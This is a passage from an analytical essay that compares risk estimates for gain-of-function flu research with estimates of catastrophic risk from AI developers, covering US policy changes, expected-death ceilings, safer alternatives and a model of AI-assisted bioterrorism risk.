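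In virology, too, other laboratories can help protect against one laboratory's virus by developing vaccines, testing drugs and noticing an outbreak. But most of this protection would come from laboratories doing other work. A second laboratory making transmissible flu does little to stop the first one's virus, so the protection was a weak reason to want more laboratories doing the ferret experiments.

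### If only the first powerful system counts

Adding up the risks from separate developers makes sense only if each developer gets a chance to cause the catastrophe. Some people expect the first sufficiently powerful AI to settle the outcome, either by causing a catastrophe or by giving its owner the means to prevent later ones. If they are right, only the risk from whichever developer builds that AI matters.

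The invented percentages for the ten unequal developers could instead be the chance that each one's first such system causes a catastrophe. If all ten build one, the combined risk is 5.9%. If only the first system built counts, and each developer is equally likely to build it, the risk is 0.59%, a tenth of that. If the reckless developer always builds it, the risk is 5%, almost as high as if all ten counted. This last case is plausible if skipping precautions saves time, as the racing model assumes.

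It is very uncertain whether the first system would determine how much risk later ones add. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a report in which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected the first leader in AI to gain compounding advantages that others could never overcome. For example, a company with better models can use them to develop the next ones faster. But a commercial lead, even a permanent one, doesn't stop a rival from building something dangerous two years later. Later developers would add no risk only if the leader were able and willing to block or contain all of them. If it couldn't, its own success would leave most of the remaining risk in place.

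Each additional laboratory that made a virus like Kawaoka's or Fouchier's added to the risk, and a pandemic from one laboratory would not have ruled out a pandemic from another. Virology has no example of a first success that made later ones irrelevant. Kawaoka's virus didn't prevent Fouchier's, and neither gave anyone the power to stop a third laboratory from making one.

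## What decisions can such a number support?

The US government has rewritten its rules for gain-of-function experiments several times since 2014, and no version has set a limit on the probability of a pandemic or on expected deaths. The estimates gave critics an argument for caution, but officials never had to accept or reject a particular figure. A regulator could still use such an estimate to cap the risk, to compare an experiment with a safer one, or to choose between closing laboratories and improving them. Some of these decisions require a far more accurate estimate than others.

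### What the US rules say

Lipsitch and Inglesby published their calculation two months after the October 2014 funding pause began, so it can't have caused the pause, though earlier estimates may have contributed. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing the most worrying projects case by case. Reviewers had to judge whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. Lipsitch told the Harvard Chan School (2018) that this was "a small step forward", but thought a proper review would reject most of the experiments.

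A broader policy followed in 2024. In May 2025, an executive order from President Trump paused research that could make a pathogen more dangerous and asked for a new policy within 120 days, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. Two days later, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would refuse new applications for such work. In June, it told researchers that it would consider no exceptions to the suspensions. In a letter on behalf of 40 organisations, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) objected that NIH had suspended dozens of grants, including some for research that scientists had long considered essential to public health.

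The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the 2024 policy, bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research at home and abroad. The ban covers any experiment that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible, and that could also have serious consequences for society. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a change from a list of regulated pathogens to an approach based on risk. But the policy gives no number for the risk. It comes closest in its definition of research that "has the potential" for an outcome, which requires that experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood".

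That likelihood is the chance that an experiment makes a microbe more dangerous, whereas the critics' *p* is the chance that the microbe then escapes and starts a pandemic. Fouchier wanted regulators to judge each laboratory by its own precautions, such as his sealed boxes and quarantine rules. Under the policy they judge the experiment instead, so better containment doesn't make a banned experiment eligible for funding.

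Research that might be dangerous can still get federal money if an independent board finds that it doesn't meet the definition of dangerous research. ASM (2026) called the distinction between "dangerous" and "potentially dangerous" research ambiguous and warned that the broad definitions would hold back work on infectious diseases. The complaint about ambiguity is fair, since one category covers a "substantial risk" of an outcome and the other covers work that "could potentially" produce it. A rough number, such as a 10% chance, would give scientists a clearer threshold, although experts could still disagree about which side of it an experiment falls on. Lipsitch, who favours stricter controls, also worried about the wording, and said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive.

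The government planned to implement the policy in mid-November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the board and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. No agency appears to have announced either by early December, so it is unclear whether they met the deadlines. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), every flagged project stays paused until both the board and the guidance are in place. A delay would therefore restrict researchers more than the new policy would, since even projects that the board might approve would have to wait.

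### A ceiling on expected deaths

Klotz came close to proposing a ceiling in the 2015 letter about Fouchier's calculation. Klotz took Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year and assumed a 10% chance that an infection starts a pandemic, which would infect 20% of 7 billion people and kill 10% of those infected, or 140 million. This gives 14 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz argued that no ethics board would approve a study of volunteers that might kill 14 people a year.

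The argument uses Fouchier's infection rate but not his spread probability, so it doesn't show that the work is unacceptable on his numbers. His spread probability was at most 0.003%, more than 3,000 times lower than the 10% in the argument. With his figures for both, the expected deaths are at most about 0.004 per laboratory-year, or one every 240 laboratory-years, which an ethics board might well accept.

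The comparison with volunteers is also imperfect. Klotz's 14 deaths are an expected value, calculated from a one-in-10-million chance of 140 million deaths, so in almost every year nobody would die. But a pandemic would kill people who, unlike volunteers, never agreed to take part.

Regulators of other hazards often cap each person's risk instead, and a common benchmark for an acceptable risk is one in a million per year. The table applies this benchmark to 14 laboratories and a world population of 7 billion. The compromise is the earlier rough estimate, which assumes that one exposure in five goes unnoticed.

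| Inputs | Expected deaths per laboratory-year | Annual risk to one person from 14 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 2,000 to 1.6 million | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 310 |
| Compromise | 7 to 5,600 | 1 in 71 million to 1 in 89,000 |
| Klotz, with Fouchier's infection rate | 14 | 1 in 36 million |
| Fouchier, with Klotz's death toll | 0.0004 to 0.004 | less than 1 in 100 billion |

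The critics' whole range is above the limit and Fouchier's estimate is far below it, so the limit doesn't resolve their dispute. The result also depends on whether the limit applies to each laboratory or to all of them together. At the low end of the critics' range, a single laboratory exposes each person to a risk of one in 3.5 million, which is within the limit. A regulator who approved laboratories one at a time could therefore approve all 14, and their combined risk would be four times the limit.

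Applying the same limit to AI is simple if the catastrophe is human extinction, because each person's risk of dying then equals the probability of the catastrophe. If the limit for the whole industry were one in a million per year, ten developers sharing it equally would each be allowed one in 10 million. In the invented example, ten companies together have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over a decade. That is about 1% per year, or 10,000 times the industry limit.

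No safety record could show that a company met such a limit. By the rule of three, that would take 30 million developer-years without a catastrophe. The company would have to argue from its safeguards, as Fouchier did, and a regulator would have good reason to distrust any such argument that put the risk at one in 10 million. In practice, a limit this strict would either ban the work or reward whoever assumed the most favourable numbers. A looser limit, such as one in 1,000 per developer-year, is easier to argue about, but it would allow 8 million expected deaths per company per year in a world of 8 billion people.

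### Comparing an experiment with a safer one

Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2015 that a rule from the Nuremberg Code, written after the trials of Nazi doctors, should apply to experiments that endanger the public as well as to experiments on people. The rule requires that an experiment produce useful results that no other method can provide. Applying it doesn't require an accurate risk estimate, because a safer project that would do as much good is the better choice whether the dangerous one has 20 expected deaths or 20,000.

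Lipsitch accepted that only a dangerous experiment can answer some narrow questions, such as how one particular virus becomes more contagious. But he told the Harvard Chan School that these weren't the questions that mattered for public health. Researchers can learn what makes flu viruses transmissible by comparing genetic sequences or experimenting with parts of a virus, and they can study many more strains this way. An international task force reached a similar view in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A Framework for Tomorrow's Pathogen Research* (2024). It recommended that research with pandemic risks have a high probability of benefiting public health, and that scientists use substitute systems where feasible, or experiments that remove abilities from existing human viruses.

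If the safer project would do somewhat less good, the risk estimate matters again, but the extra risk must be weighed against only the extra benefit. Suppose that natural flu pandemics kill an average of 100,000 people a year and that an experiment's results stay useful for 20 years, a period in which these pandemics would kill 2 million people. For a virus as deadly as the 1918 flu, the critics' inputs gave 4,200 to 42,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year. To break even, a laboratory-year of experiments would have to prevent between 0.2% and 2% of the 2 million deaths, which is conceivable. But if a safer project could prevent 90% as many deaths, the dangerous one would have to prevent between 2% and 21% of them, because only a tenth of its benefit would be additional.

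One more AI developer may also add little benefit, since existing companies already offer similar products. Taking customers from a rival is worth a lot to its investors but little to anyone else. It benefits society mostly by making useful advances arrive sooner or cost less. Suppose those advances would save a million lives a year and the new developer brings them forward by a month. That would save about 83,000 lives, so the developer would do more good than harm only if it added less than about a one-in-100,000 chance of human extinction. If the advances would save 10 million lives a year, the limit would be about one in 10,000.

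These figures count only people alive today. Including future generations, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie did for pandemics, would make the acceptable risk far smaller. A developer could also reduce the danger from its rivals, which would count as a benefit. Reasonable people will disagree about both points, so a regulator would have to decide how to count benefits before judging whether they exceed the risk.

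### Fewer laboratories or safer ones

In the formula, halving the number of laboratories reduces risk as much as halving *p*. Klotz wanted to do both, either by restricting the work to a few special BSL-4 laboratories with extraordinary precautions or by redesigning it so that nobody had to create a live transmissible virus. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the United States should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting the research.

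Closing laboratories may reduce risk less than the formula implies. Under the formula, going from 14 laboratories to two cuts risk sevenfold, but if the remaining two take over all the experiments, the hours of dangerous work stay the same, and the number of infections may too. Concentrating the work helps if the two laboratories are safer per hour of work, which is plausible because equipping two laboratories with the best containment costs less than equipping 14. Closing the most careless laboratories would help more than closing average ones, but regulators would first have to identify the careless ones.

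Better reporting would help with that. A draft NIH policy (2026) would require the institutions it supports to report all incidents at BSL-3 and BSL-4, including potential exposures. It would cover natural pathogens that infect people, whereas the current rules apply only to work with engineered or synthetic genetic material. To calculate a rate, officials would also need to know how many hours people work at each level.

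AI may increase the number of places doing risky biology, whatever happens to the flu laboratories. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will let more people attempt advanced experiments, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories without proper safety training. It recommends that AI companies require proof of biosafety standards before giving anyone access to models with dangerous biological capabilities. This would address both the number of places doing the work and the risk at each, since fewer untrained people could do it and the rest would be more careful.

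The same choice arises with AI developers. Suppose ten companies each have a 0.1% annual risk of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 1%. Admitting an eleventh would add about 0.1 percentage points, and cutting the existing companies' risk by a tenth would offset that, unless the newcomer also made them hurry. A regulator could set a limit on the industry's total risk and admit a newcomer only if the total would stay within it. Merging the ten companies into two might weaken the race between them, but would otherwise reduce the risk little if the two trained and ran as many systems as the ten had. Either policy requires someone to estimate each company's *p*, and every company would benefit from a low estimate.

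### Counting people instead of laboratories

The closest existing calculation for AI is in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), which estimates how much future AI could raise the risk that one person, or a very small group, engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model's unit of exposure is a person who could carry out such an attack, not a laboratory.

The model divides people into about 150,000 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, 20 million people with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. For each group, Righetti estimated how many could make a virus, how many of those the authorities would stop, and how many would try in a given year. In the model, an attack has about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, which would kill about 2.5 million people.

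Righetti then supposed that AI could teach laboratory skills well enough for another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it could also help plan the attack.

| | Without this AI | With this AI, before safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People capable of an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90% range for that chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
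| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

In Righetti's model, AI increases the number of capable people elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic only about sevenfold, because the people it makes capable are less likely to try to cause one than experienced biologists are. Treating the two groups separately improves on Klotz's formula, which treats every laboratory alike. The inputs about intent are the weakest. Righetti assumed that about 0.3 per million experienced biologists would try in a given year, and there have been too few attacks to check a rate that low.

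The extra 12,000 deaths a year also depend on which average one uses. Multiplying the central 1.0% by the central 2.5 million gives 25,000 deaths a year, not 14,000, probably mainly because the published figures are medians, the middle results of many simulations. With a range as lopsided as 1,200 to 305,000 deaths, the mean can be several times the median. A limit on expected deaths should use the mean, because the purpose of the limit is to guard against rare, terrible outcomes.

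Righetti valued the extra deaths at about $100 billion a year and concluded that such an AI would meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the model gave lower estimates, with a median increase from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths. At the same value per life, that is about $50 billion, half the threshold. The comparison is loose in any case, because OpenAI's definition describes the size of a harm, while these estimates multiply size by probability. The result is more useful as a reason to add safeguards than as proof that a model has crossed the threshold, since a cheap safeguard is worth having whether the harm is valued at $50 billion or $100 billion a year.

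### Risk limits and capability limits

Most AI companies that set thresholds define them by what a model can do, because they can test that. Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose capability thresholds, and then make decisions mainly by those thresholds. Righetti's risk model shows how this could work. A company can't observe a 1.0% annual chance of an epidemic, but it could run a randomised trial to see whether another 10% of science graduates can make a virus with its AI model's help.

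The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. Companies that sign it must define risk levels in terms of capabilities and may add probability estimates, but the code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, published the same year by Wisakanto and colleagues, borrows methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors trace how a system could cause harm, place each route to harm in a band of likelihood and severity, and record their assumptions. Bands make sense when the evidence can't support a precise figure, but two routes in the same band may differ greatly in risk.

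A capability threshold is only as reliable as the calculation that connects it to harm. If Righetti's estimate of intent is ten times too low, the same trial result corresponds to ten times the risk. The threshold also has to change when defences do, because a capability that is dangerous today may pose less risk once companies that sell synthetic DNA screen every order.

### Who should make the estimate

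Under the 2026 gain-of-function policy, scientists first judge whether their own proposals could be dangerous, and their institutions certify that judgment. The independent board reviews proposals that the scientists, institutions or funding agencies flag. It may also audit up to 25% of the proposals that scientists declared harmless. A scientist who wrongly declares a project harmless therefore has a good chance of avoiding the board's review, though the penalty can be five years without federal funding.

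AI companies have the same conflict of interest and more money at stake. They also know far more about their unreleased models than anyone else, so an outside assessor without access would mostly be guessing. Outsiders can be biased too, as Klotz's mix of inputs suggests. A regulator could require each company to publish its inputs and pay an independent group to produce a rival estimate from the same data. Fouchier and his critics did something like this in 2015, without planning to.
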